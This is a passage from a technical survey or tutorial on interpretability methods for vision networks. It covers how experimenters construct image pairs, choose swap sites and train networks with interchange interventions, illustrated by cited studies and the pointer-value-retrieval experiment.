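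For other concepts, one can look for two photographs whose labels differ in one word. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) calls these semantic image pairs. One dataset it uses, SVO-Probes, labels each photograph with a subject, a verb and an object, which gives pairs such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Another contains the same kind of object in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and a third contains faces with different expressions.

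Both images are real, but they match only in their labels. The camera angle, the lawn and the animal's position can all differ. Golovanevsky and colleagues argue that image encoders are robust to minor changes of context, so an experimenter needs to control only the labelled content. This seems reasonable for finding out roughly which layers matter, but it is less convincing for testing a single variable, because a swap copies everything the site contains, including any unlabelled differences.

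Another option is to keep the same image and change the question. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry. They asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture is or what colour a strawberry usually is. Because both runs use the same image, pixel differences can't explain the effect of a swap. The swap tests how the model selects between information in the image and what it learned in training. It can't test a visual variable, because none changes between the runs.

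The choice of pair affects which attention heads a search finds. Lietzow and colleagues looked for heads whose output shifted the answer when copied from one run to the other, and then set the output of those heads to zero. In Qwen-VL 3B, this changed 84.9% of the answers about the usual colour but 1.4% of the answers about the visible colour. They then repeated the search with pairs that had the same question but different images, one in the normal colour and one recoloured. Zeroing the heads from this search changed 1.4% of the answers about the usual colour and 40.6% of those about the visible colour.

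Lietzow and colleagues stress the overlap between the two searches. Across their five models, the first search also found 61% of the heads from the second, and answers about the visible colour were harder to disrupt overall. For Qwen-VL 3B, though, the pattern reversed, so anyone claiming that particular heads matter has to specify what varied within the pairs. Lietzow and colleagues suggest crossing the two designs, so that both the question and the image vary.

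### Edited photographs and their side effects

Composites restore some of the control that drawings offer. The experimenter cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into another, so the object changes while the background and position stay fixed. But the pasted object keeps its original lighting, lacks a matching shadow and may have a visible edge. If only the source image contains a pasted object, that edge is a second difference between the images. Pasting an object into both images avoids this but makes both look a bit odd.

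Generative models can blend the change into the scene. For questions such as "Is the object red?", *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used a language model to propose a substitute, such as green, a segmentation model to outline the object, and an image editor to repaint only that region. Wang and colleagues inspected the results by hand and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or had changed something outside the region. Golovanevsky and colleagues also tried editing images with Stable Diffusion and got results very similar to those from their matched photographs, although some images had artefacts such as extra fingers. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes edits whose success depended on which synonym the prompt used, and which often altered unrelated attributes or the background.

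Even a small side effect of an image edit can mislead the experimenter. Bjøru and colleagues used a generative model to change one attribute of a face at a time, and recorded how often a classifier's prediction changed from young to old. Making the hair grey changed the prediction in about 32% of cases. However, the generator had learned age as a choice between "young" and "old", so it could shift a person's apparent age even when only the hair should have changed. If a face is close to the classifier's decision boundary, this shift may be enough to change the prediction, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the change to the hair. Bjøru and colleagues point out this problem, and they checked their images only by eye.

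Newer work automates the check. For each edit in *SafetyPairs* (2025), a language model writes about five yes-or-no questions, covering both facts that should have changed and facts that should have stayed the same. A second model answers them from the edited image, and the edit passes only if every answer is as expected. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) compares the images directly, requiring enough change inside the region marked for editing and very little outside it. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) combines a checklist of concepts with a measure of how different the two images look overall.

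All of these checks can miss unintended changes. Questions catch only the side effects that someone thought to ask about. Comparing the images by region misses changes inside the edited region, such as a dog that changes breed along with its colour. It can also reject a correct edit, because removing an object should also remove its shadow, which may fall outside that region.

Choosing easier edits also avoids some bad ones. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) allows only edits that change a single object or attribute and make one answer clearly true and the original answer clearly false. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 images and cost about 643 yuan in total, so money is no longer much of an obstacle.

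Even a perfect edit may leave traces of the generator in one image of the pair. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) addresses this by having the same image model redraw the unedited photographs without changing their content. Both images then share whatever look the model gives its output, but neither is a real photograph. The paper also had to reject many edits, which fits the idea that image models favour familiar attributes. Such a bias would make it harder to create images with unusual attributes, such as an animal with an unusual number of legs.

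### Adding noise

Before these methods, researchers often damaged the image instead of changing a concept in it. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, a model that answers questions about images, in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*. They multiplied all 577 vectors that represent an image by random noise until the answer was wrong. Then they copied internal states from the run without noise into the noisy run, one at a time, and measured how much each one restored the correct answer. They tried noise levels from 0.1 to 30 and chose 5, so that restoring the answer was neither trivial nor impossible.

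Using noise works with any photograph and requires no second image. But a noisy image has no definite value for shape or colour, so a concept model makes no prediction about it. Swapping activations between the original and noisy images can show that some part of the network helps to produce the right answer, but not which concept that part represents.

Noise can also change how the network works. Using noise, Palit and colleagues found that mainly the final layers of BLIP mattered. When Golovanevsky and colleagues compared noise with semantic image pairs, noise again pointed to the last layer, while the pairs also showed effects in early and middle layers. Salazar and colleagues found a clearer difference still when they asked what shape or object an image showed. With proper pairs, copying the question's tokens changed none of the answers on drawings and 3.3% of those on photographs. When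 they replaced the base image with noise, copying the same tokens was enough to produce the right answer for all the drawings and 81.9% of the photographs. The question's tokens contain the information, but the model normally relies on the image tokens and uses the question's tokens only as a fallback. Noise is still used, for example in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies it to all visual tokens.

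### A ResNet-18 and three invented classes

Even well-controlled pairs can give a misleading result if the network's training images had redundant cues. A student project from 2024 is a good example. Bunnapradist, in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a course report at Stanford, trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, to recognise three invented classes:

| Class | Shapes | Background |
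|---|---|---|
| blicket | circle and square | yellow |
| dax | circle and triangle | pink |
| wug | square and triangle | light blue |

Circles were always purple, squares green and triangles red. The network classified every training and test image correctly. Bunnapradist then made 60 image pairs for each of three concepts. In each pair, the source differed from the base in one feature. For example, the base might be a blicket and the source a blicket on a pink background, and after the swap the network should output "dax". DAS learned a rotation for each concept. Interchange intervention accuracy was 95% for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Bunnapradist concluded that the network depends most on the background.

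With 60 pairs, the standard errors of the two lower scores are about six points each, so the order of shape colour and shape type is uncertain. The background clearly scores highest, but this may reflect the training images more than anything general about the network. In those images, the background, the two shapes and the two shape colours each identify the class on their own, so a network can learn any one of these cues, or a mixture, and still get every image right. The background is probably the easiest to learn because it fills most of the picture. A circle of radius 15 and a square of side 30 together cover less than 3% of a 244 × 244 image. Bunnapradist also calls the background a shortcut and recommends a more balanced dataset. If the backgrounds had been random during training, the network would have had to use the shapes, and the ranking would presumably have been different.

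The redundancy also makes the predicted answers questionable. An image with a blicket's shapes on a dax's background belongs to no class. "Dax" is the right prediction only if the background alone determines the class, and the predictions behind the other two scores are right only if shape colour alone or shape type alone determines it. These three concept models agree on every training image but contradict each other on the modified ones, so at most one can be right. Yet all three scored far above the 33% expected from guessing.

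The network may weigh all three cues, or DAS may have found directions that force the desired answer. The report gives neither results on held-out pairs nor a random-rotation baseline, both of which would help to decide between these explanations. Running the network on the source images without a swap would also help. If the network calls a blicket on a pink background a dax, the background outweighs the other two cues together.

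### Keeping only the pairs that the network answers correctly

Most networks, unlike Bunnapradist's, make some mistakes on ordinary images. Experimenters usually discard the pairs in which these mistakes occur, so that they don't count against the alignment, but this can remove most of the data. Lietzow and colleagues started with 467 recoloured objects and kept between 73 and 212, depending on the model. They kept an object only if the model gave the visible colour when asked about the picture and the usual colour when asked what colour the object usually is. The second requirement was hard to meet, as the five models gave the usual colour in only 17.7% to 55.7% of cases when shown a recoloured object. The experiments therefore show how a model overrides the visible colour when it succeeds, but exclude the failures, which were more common for four of the five models. Each model also ends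 up with a different set of images, which may partly explain differences between models.

Sometimes the filter removes answers that are wrong only in form. Golovanevsky and colleagues gave BLIP two options for each photograph in SVO-Probes and required an exact match, including capitalisation and verb form. BLIP got 16.1% right, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the discarded answers were probably right in substance.

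Lucky guesses can still pass a filter for correct answers. In the drawn scenes of Salazar and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 28.5% of the questions about relations correctly, and 24.8% without seeing the image, so most of its correct answers were probably luck. Requiring correct answers to both images in a pair helps, since a model that picks one of four answers at random gets both right in only one of 16 pairs on average.

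Wang and colleagues instead kept an example only if the model answered correctly on the original image and no longer gave that answer after the edit. This filter guarantees that there is an effect to trace, but it removes the cases in which the edit didn't change the answer, which may be the best evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

A concept model that describes the network, rather than just the task, should also predict the network's mistakes. It would therefore be useful to report the score on all pairs alongside the filtered score, and the number of pairs the filter removed.

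## Choosing what to swap: image regions, tokens or directions

To specify a swap, an experimenter chooses a site in the network and what to replace there. A site is a layer and some of its patches, tokens or grid positions. Each of these holds a vector, and the swap can replace all or part of it. The part may be a few neurons, a subspace like those DAS learns, or some features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

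Suppose the base image shows a red circle and a red square. The source image has a blue square where the circle was and a green circle where the square was. Each object fills four patches, and we want to copy colour.

| Site | Swapping the whole vector | Swapping only the neurons, subspace or features that encode colour |
|---|---|---|
| One of the circle's patches | Replaces everything stored in a quarter of the circle | Makes a quarter of the circle blue |
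| All four of the circle's patches | Replaces the red circle with a blue square | Makes the circle blue |
| All patches | Replaces both objects and the background | Makes the circle blue and the square green |
| CLS token | Replaces the summary of the image at that layer | Changes the colours in the summary, if it stores them separately |

When a swap fails, we can't tell whether we chose the wrong patches or the wrong directions, since either mistake alone can cause the failure. The table also depends on information about an object staying in that object's patches, which becomes less true in deeper layers.

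### How information spreads across the image

In a convolutional network, the architecture limits the spread, because each unit can be affected only by a limited area of the image, called its receptive field. With 3 × 3 kernels, the receptive field is three pixels wide after one layer, five after two and seven after three. Pooling makes it grow faster, because neighbouring grid positions then lie several pixels apart in the image. An alignment with regions of the feature map, like the quadrants in the next section's experiment, is therefore easiest to justify in early layers.

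Attention can spread information across the whole image in a single layer, so for transformers the spread has to be measured. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, did this for the vision encoders of three models. They drew scatter plots with up to 16 coloured shapes and asked about counts, coordinates, distances, extremes and means. For pairs of plots, they replaced tokens from one plot with those from the other, the source. They swapped the tokens that covered data points, all the other tokens, or the full layer. In the earliest layer, swapping the data-point tokens was enough to produce the source's answer every time, as expected, because a swap before the first attention block amounts to exchanging the pictures. In deeper layers, the data-point tokens mattered less relative to the whole layer,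 while the other tokens mattered about as much as before or more. Swapping the full layer consistently produced the source's answer more often than swapping either group, so the answer came to depend on both.

In *Where To Look?*, S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) added noise to an image, restored one token at a time in CLIP's image encoder, and measured how much of the match between image and caption came back. Across 100 samples, a token's effect hardly correlated with its overlap with the object in the caption (correlation 0.062). One token with an overlap score of only 0.049 restored 72% of the match.

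That example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the token could be in the middle of the object. The overlap score is the area shared by the patch and the object's bounding box, divided by the total area they cover, so a patch completely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20, or 0.05. Pooling objects of different sizes also lowers the correlation. Several other influential tokens did not overlap with the object at all, which is better evidence.

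Sparse-autoencoder features can also appear far from their cause. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature in a CLIP model that they call "despair". In one image it was strongest on a patch of floor, but its activation depended on spilled pills elsewhere. They traced each activation back to the input patches that drove it, and checked the result by adding patches to a blank image in order of importance. The traced patches restored the feature faster than the patches where it was most active. By their manual count, such features were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14% of the 100 they inspected at layer 22. An experimenter who swaps a feature only on the patches showing the relevant object may therefore miss where the network stores it.

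The right site can also depend on the question the model is asked. Salazar and colleagues swapped all the image tokens in one layer at a time. For questions about what an object is, this worked throughout the language model. For questions about how two objects are arranged, it stopped working after the middle layers, because the information had moved to the question's tokens. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question's tokens also mattered for identifying objects. If swapping image tokens fails in a late layer, the reason may therefore be only that the model has already read the information from them.

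### Background patches used as storage

Some transformers reuse patches of plain background to store information about the whole image. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that about 2% of the output tokens of DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens usually came from patches that looked like their neighbours, such as patches of sky or wall.

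Darcet and colleagues used linear probes to compare tokens that have long vectors with ordinary ones. A probe correctly identified the patch's position for 22.8% of the long vectors and 41.7% of the others, and the long vectors were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels. But they contained much more information about the image as a whole. From one randomly chosen token, a classifier recognised the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy if the token was long and 17.1% if it was ordinary. The network had apparently discarded unneeded local details from these tokens and used them to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues retrained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image, the long patch vectors disappeared.

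*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) found that retraining was unnecessary. Fewer than ten neurons in one layer of an OpenCLIP model seemed to create the long vectors. Copying these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and setting them to zero elsewhere moved the storage to that patch. The storage could also be moved to an extra, untrained token outside the image, and the model's ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%. Setting the neurons to zero everywhere, without providing a new place for the storage, reduced accuracy by about 20%.

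This matters when an experimenter swaps the background as a control, expecting no effect. If the background contains storage, the swap may copy information about the source's objects. The storage may also sit in different patches in the two images, so a patch-by-patch swap can delete it from the base or add a second copy. Moving the storage to an extra token before the experiment would avoid both problems and give it a site of its own. Networks trained with registers need the same care. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) suggests that their CLS token may take its information mainly from the registers instead of the patches.

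Finding storage patches requires a threshold for how long a vector must be. Darcet and colleagues chose one by hand after seeing that the lengths fell into two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) takes the longest 2% in each model. This rule labels some patches as "outliers" even in a model with no storage patches.

Not every task depends on these patches. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, replaced tokens with an average vector just before they entered LLaVA's language model. Replacing the high-norm tokens made the model omit an object it had previously mentioned in 5% of cases, while replacing the object's own tokens did so in 33%. But the vision encoder had already finished by then, so it may have already used the information stored in these patches.

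### The end of the image encoder

CLIP ends its image processing with a single vector, the final CLS token (or pooled vector), which it multiplies by a projection matrix to place the image in the space shared with captions. Thube (2025), in *Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models*, patched these late components and individual attention heads, using statements about where objects are. Patching single heads did little, but patching the pooled and projection components moved the result towards the correct text by an average of about 0.05 to 0.07 in cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. Patching in activity from randomly chosen runs had a smaller effect.

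An effect at this site is unsurprising, since all of CLIP's information about the image passes through it, not just the spatial relation. There is also a problem with the pairs, which Thube describes as two prompts with the same image. CLIP's image encoder never receives the prompt, so its activity would be identical in both runs. The shifts must come from the text encoder or from some other difference between the runs, and these would imply different things about where CLIP represents the relation.

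### Objects that cover several patches

If an object fills four patches, its colour might be stored in all of them or in only one. To test a strict version of the first possibility, Lepori and colleagues trained one rotation and one mask for all four patches. They also shuffled the source object's patches during training, so the top right of the base object might receive its colour from the bottom left of the source object. This can work only if every patch carries the whole object's colour in the same directions. As a control, they copied from the wrong object in the source image, which produced the predicted answers no more often than chance.

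There is independent evidence that patches contain information about which object they belong to. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell whether two patches show the same object. The best accuracy was 90.2% for DINOv2 and 82.9% for CLIP, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images, reached only 76.3%. Singal (2026) reports in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* that the signal fades with the distance between the patches and is weaker for large objects. One shared subspace may therefore work better for a small drawn shape than for a bus that fills half the photograph.

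Objects in photographs rarely fit the grid. Researchers usually outline the object, take every token the outline touches, and repeat the experiment with a smaller and a larger region. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, did this by replacing tokens with an average vector. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA-7B.

| Tokens replaced | Share of image | Naming the object | Drawing a box around it |
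|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 58.1% | 35.3% |
| Object without its outer ring | 3% | 55.3% | 31.7% |
| Object | 8% | 19.4% | 5.9% |
| Object plus one ring of neighbours | 14% | 11.3% | 0.7% |
| Random tokens | 8% | 56.6% | 35.1% |

Replacing only the inside of the object reduced performance only slightly, so the outer ring must be enough for both tasks in most cases. A swap that misses some of the object's patches may therefore fail, because those patches still describe the base object. Including too many patches seems safer than including too few, but the extra ones bring in background. The random tokens are a useful control for the number of tokens replaced.

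Some models also process the same object twice. InternVL receives a small version of the full image along with enlarged tiles. Removing the object's tokens from the small version lowered the accuracy of the boxes by 36.4 points, and removing them from the tiles lowered it by 9.7. Removing both lowered it by 61.4, more than the two effects combined, so a swap in such a model needs to cover both copies.

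### When the objects are in different places

If the source object is on the left and the base object is on the right, the experimenter can match patches by image position or by the object they show. Tartaglini and colleagues matched by position, copying every patch that contained a data point in either plot. This adds the source point at its original position and replaces the base point with blank background. Matching by position suits questions about coordinates, because the swap is supposed to change the position.

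Copying only colour requires matching the patches by object, so the alignment needs a rule such as "the patches of the left-hand object" instead of fixed coordinates. Mueller and colleagues allow such rules in *MIB*, where the position of the token that holds the right answer depends on the length of the question. Swapping whole vectors is risky because a patch token also encodes its own position, so moving it to another part of the image may give the network contradictory information about where the object is. Swapping only a colour subspace can leave the position information unchanged, provided that colour and position don't share directions.

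The order of the tokens can matter as well as their content. Schaumlöffel and colleagues copied an object's tokens into the ring of patches around it, and the models drew larger boxes. Shuffling the tokens within the object barely affected LLaVA's boxes but reduced InternVL's accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%. It didn't affect naming in either model. Position may also be encoded outside the objects, since *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds information about left-right order in the background.

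### Whole vectors, neurons, subspaces and features

*MIB* provides the most systematic comparison of what to replace at a given site. Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the useful neurons, principal components (the directions in which a layer's activity varies most) or sparse-autoencoder features. With DAS, they also learned the directions themselves. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy for three variables, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

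| What the swap replaces | Position of the right answer, Gemma-2 | Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace learned by DAS | 76% (88%) | 75% (85%) | 54% (65%) |
| Selected neurons | 63% (80%) | 66% (71%) | 47% (58%) |
| Selected principal components | 64% (81%) | 63% (70%) | 37% (56%) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54% (70%) | 64% (72%) | 38% (55%) |
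| Whole vector | 43% (74%) | 48% (62%) | 35% (45%) |

DAS usually performed best, and autoencoder features were generally no better than plain neurons. Mueller and colleagues don't find the success of DAS surprising, because only DAS uses the concept model to construct its directions. One exception was the carried digit in Gemma-2, where DAS reached 35% at its best layer, compared with 43% for neurons, although Mueller and colleagues consider all the results for that model to be at chance. The autoencoders were existing public ones, so other autoencoders might do better.

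All of this evidence comes from language models working on text. No vision study seems to compare the same range of options. The closest is *Believing Is Seeing* (2026), which patched the image tokens of three vision-language models with activity from an edited copy of the same image. Patching whole vectors scored 70%, 77% and 73%, and patching a subspace of 256 principal components scored 63%, 69% and 67%, even though its directions came from a different source of images. The subspace therefore captures most of the effect, but 256 directions can hold many concepts at once. The comparison also doesn't include neurons, autoencoder features or DAS.

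One practical advantage of autoencoder features for images is that an experimenter can look for them without already having a concept model. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes such features in patch tokens and reconstructs an image from the result to see what they represent. It also notes that changes to patches often have no direct connection to the network's prediction, and looks for the patch features that support each feature of the CLS token. This search could suggest a variable and a site, which the experimenter would then have to test with a swap.

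### Searching over many sites

ViT-Base has 12 layers with 197 tokens each, which gives 2,364 sites even if the experimenter swaps only single tokens. If none of them carries the variable, a swap at any site scores 50% on average. But if the experimenter tests every site on 100 pairs, each score has a standard error of five points, and the best site would score about 67% if the errors were independent. Scores at neighbouring sites tend to rise and fall together, which lowers this figure, but trying several subspaces at each site raises it. On 100 new pairs, the same site would score 50% on average.

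The same bias affects graded scores. For the language-vision model Qwen-2.5, S and colleagues report that the most influential token restored 54% of the match on average, with a standard deviation of 38 points between runs. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, so that token would probably restore less of the match if the experiment were repeated.

It is safer to learn the directions on one set of pairs, choose the layer, tokens and number of dimensions on another, and measure the final score on a third. *MIB* provides training, validation and test sets for this purpose, and Lepori and colleagues also kept the three separate. It also helps to report scores for the other sites. In the table above, whole vectors reached 74% for the answer's position in the best layer but averaged only 43%, so reporting only the best score would make them look much more reliable than they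 are.

The final pairs should also differ in kind from those used in the search. One of *MIB*'s private test sets, for example, contains names and objects that appear in none of the public data. For the same-different task, an experimenter could reserve some shapes and colours for the final test, to check whether the chosen directions encode colour in general or only the colours used to select them.

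## A convolutional network trained to follow a pointer

In the experiments so far, researchers started with a trained network and looked for a concept model that fit it. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues chose a concept model and an alignment first, then trained a convolutional network until its answers after a swap matched the concept model's predictions.

They borrowed a task that Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021), in *Pointer Value Retrieval*, had designed to find out whether networks learn a rule or only match new inputs to similar training examples. Each image is a 2 × 2 grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The digit in the top left is a pointer, and its value determines which of the other three digits is the right answer. As a concept model, with one variable per corner:

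```
answer = digit_TR (top right)      if digit_TL is 0, 1, 2 or 3
         digit_BL (bottom left)    if digit_TL is 4, 5 or 6
         digit_BR (bottom right)   if digit_TL is 7, 8 or 9
```

Geiger and colleagues look up the correct label for each of the four small pictures, so the model leaves out how to read a handwritten digit.

Here are two images for a swap:

```
base:    5  8        source:    9  0
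         2  6                   7  3
```

In the base image, the 5 selects the bottom left, so the answer is 2. In the source image, the 9 selects the bottom right, so the answer is 3. If we copy digit_TL from the source into the base, the pointer becomes 9 and selects the base's bottom-right digit, so the concept model predicts 6. The two images are a good pair because neither has this answer. Copying digit_BL instead should give 7, and copying digit_TR should change nothing, because the base's pointer doesn't select that corner.

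### The combinations left out of training

Zhang and colleagues made a hard version of the task by leaving certain digits out of certain corners of the training images. These images never have a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right, a 4, 5 or 6 in the bottom left, or a 0, 7, 8 or 9 in the bottom right. In the test images, each of these corners has only the digits that were left out of it in training. The pointer can be any digit in both sets.

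A network that had learned the rule should still pass the test, because every digit appears in training both as a pointer and as the right answer. A 2, for example, can be the answer in the bottom left or the bottom right, though never in the top right.

Zhang and colleagues tried two networks, a ResNet and a VGG. When the training images had no such gaps, both reached 100% on new images. With the gaps, they still reached 100% on the training images, but their test accuracy fell below the 10% expected from guessing. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues looked at the raw scores for test images with a 0 as the pointer. The network trained with the gaps gave very low scores to 1, 2 and 3, the only possible answers for these images. In its training data, a pointer of 0 had never appeared with any of those answers, and the network had learned this pattern, which made it systematically wrong on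 the test.

### Four quadrants of a feature map

Geiger and colleagues used the same ResNet-18 design. They aligned the four digit variables with the four quadrants of the feature maps just after the first max-pooling step, which shrinks each map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. In Zhang and colleagues' images, each digit lies somewhere within its own 40 × 40 pixel block, and the four blocks form an 80 × 80 image. A standard ResNet-18 reduces this to a 20 × 20 grid with 64 channels by the end of the max-pooling step. Each quadrant therefore holds 10 × 10 × 64 = 6,400 numbers, and a swap replaces all of them.

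In early trials, Geiger and colleagues found that each quadrant had to lie directly above its own digit. They attribute this to the locality of convolutions. At this depth, each grid position depends on an area of only 11 by 11 pixels, so the bottom-right quadrant can't contain information about the top-left digit, regardless of training.

Layers closer to the classifier didn't work either. By the last block, an image of this size has shrunk to a 3 × 3 grid, which doesn't divide into quadrants, and every position can depend on the whole image.

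### Interchange intervention training

Interchange intervention training uses the result of the swap test as a loss to train the network, with the swap site fixed. DAS also uses this result as a loss, but it freezes the network and learns where to make the swap.

1. Choose the concept model and the alignment.
2. Draw a base image, a source image and a corner.
3. Make the swap in the concept model. The resulting answer becomes the training label.
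4. Make the same swap in the network, at that corner's quadrant.
5. Compare the network's answer with the label, and change the weights to reduce the error.
6. Repeat over many pairs, alongside ordinary training on unswapped images.

The loss is the same cross-entropy as in DAS, summed over pairs and corners.

In step 5, the gradient travels back from the answer through the layers until it reaches the swapped layer, where it splits. The part for the swapped quadrant continues into the source image's run, and the rest continues into the base image's run. Both runs use the same weights, so the early layers receive two corrections from a single swap.

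The first AND network shows the split on a small scale. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h1 gave an output of −0.05, although the concept model predicts "true". One training update raised the weight from x1 to h1 from 0.45 to 0.5012 through the source run, and the weight from x2 to h2 from 0.50 to 0.5512 through the base run. The two weights of 0.05 didn't change, because their inputs were 0 in the runs that supplied h1 and h2. These increases, with small changes to the output weights and the bias, raised the output of the same swap to about 0.13, which counts as "true".

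Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the concept model is a causal abstraction of the network. No term in the sum can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero, and a term is zero only if the network and the concept model agree on that swap. The converse doesn't hold, since the repaired AND network agrees with its concept model on every swap but its loss is above zero. Cross-entropy never reaches zero in training, and nobody can train on every pair, so the trained network still has to pass the test on new pairs.

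### Swaps between corners

All four variables take values from 0 to 9, and all four quadrants have the same size. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat them as variables of one type and also swap between corners:

```
typed_swap(M, b, s, V, V') = output of M on b, after setting V' to
                             the value that V takes when M runs on s
```

Suppose the base image has a 1 as its pointer and an 8 in the top right, so its answer is 8. If we copy the 3 from the bottom right of the source image above into the base's top right, the concept model predicts 3.

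This answer is withheld from the training images, none of which has a 3 in the top right. Swaps within one corner can't produce it, because a digit copied from the top right of a training image is never a 1, 2 or 3. If all digits are equally common, about 8% of typed swaps between training images have a withheld combination as their answer. Typed swaps therefore create, inside the network, examples that the split removes from the data, and the test results have to be read with that in mind.

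### Results

| Training method | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Multi-task | 99.64% | 0.00% | 89.35% | 20.50% |
| Interchange, without typed swaps | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
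| Interchange and multi-task | 99.60% | 96.01% | 99.10% | 96.64% |

Interchange training raised the network's test accuracy from 0% to nearly 94%, but only with typed swaps. Without them, the network agreed with the concept model on almost every swap between training images and still failed the test. A high IIA on familiar images therefore doesn't show that a network follows the general rule. The rules "follow the pointer" and "follow the pointer, but never answer 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer is 0 to 3" give the same predictions until a swap produces one of the missing combinations.

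Data augmentation fills the same gap with ordinary images. Geiger and colleagues cut a random quadrant out of one image, pasted it into a random quadrant of another, and labelled the result with the concept model. This raised test accuracy to 90.90% and test IIA to 92.00% without any internal swaps during training. They point out that augmentation reduces the difference between the training and test images but doesn't remove it. Most of the improvement over standard training seems to come from the new combinations, and swapping inside the network adds about three points. They report only one figure for each method, without the spread between runs, so it's hard to say how reliable that three-point difference is.

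The position of the site probably explains why pasting works so well. An 11-pixel window can contain a stroke or a corner, but not usually a whole digit, so the network can't have recognised the digits yet. Swapping a quadrant at this layer is nearly the same as pasting one picture over another. The test IIA of 94.85% supports the claim that the later layers treat the four quadrants as separate, replaceable inputs and combine them as the pointer rule requires. It doesn't show that the site holds the number 3 rather than a picture of a 3, or locate the selection step.

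A language task in the same paper gives the opposite result. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge how two sentences are related, and aligned a variable for the relation between two phrases with one of several layers. Data augmentation gave excellent accuracy but very low IIA, while interchange training brought both close to 100% when the site was in layer 6 or later. So when the variable lies further from the input, correct answers on recombined examples don't guarantee the intended structure, and training on internal swaps makes a large difference.

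For comparison, Geiger and colleagues used multi-task training, in which they attached a linear classifier to each quadrant and trained the network so that the classifier could read the digit from it. On its own, this left the test accuracy at 0% and hardly changed the IIA. Making the digit easier to read evidently didn't make the network use it according to the rule, just as a probe's success in reading a concept doesn't show that the network uses it. Combining multi-task training with interchange training gave the best results in the table.

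The standard network's IIA of 88.80% on training images looks high for a network that wasn't trained to match the concept model. Geiger and colleagues take it as a sign that ResNets are naturally modular, since convolutions keep information in place. However, many of the swaps shouldn't change the answer, because they replace a digit that the pointer doesn't select or change the pointer to another digit that selects the same corner. If all digits were equally common, swaps that never changed the network's answer would still match the concept model's prediction in a little over 60% of cases.

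The 20.60% on test images is also odd, because the same network gets none of those images right. If the scoring also uses typed swaps, about 17% of those swaps turn a withheld combination into a familiar one, for example by moving a 5 into the top right. A network could then score 17% without having learned anything about the withheld combinations. But this explanation doesn't fit every row, because the network trained without typed swaps could hardly have reached 99.47% on the training images if its score included swaps between corners.

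### What ordinary training produces

The pointer network shows that researchers can build a chosen structure into a network and then verify it, provided they fix the alignment in advance. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the causal model or alignment, which is then "tested or imposed". The result isn't evidence that networks learn the pointer rule on their own, and the standard network clearly didn't.

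*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of the task with three coloured digits. A pointer below 5 selects the left digit, a higher one selects the right digit, and the network must say whether the selected digit is at least 5. In the training images, high digits were close to red and low digits close to green. Plain convolutional networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when Khanzadeh and colleagues edited one digit at a time, the networks mislabelled 26% of the edited images, because they had learned to follow colour instead of shape. Giving one digit in ten a random colour during training reduced this error rate to 3%.

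They also built networks with a decoy, a unit that responds to the pointer but has no influence on which digit the network selects. They then audited these networks with a procedure that intervenes only where the candidate concept models disagree. In every candidate, the unit influenced the selection, so the procedure never tested whether it did in the network. When the procedure could make larger changes, including to the unit itself, 97% of its runs ended with an invalid certificate. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of those certificates as invalid, so it is useful to include some swaps that nobody expects to be informative.

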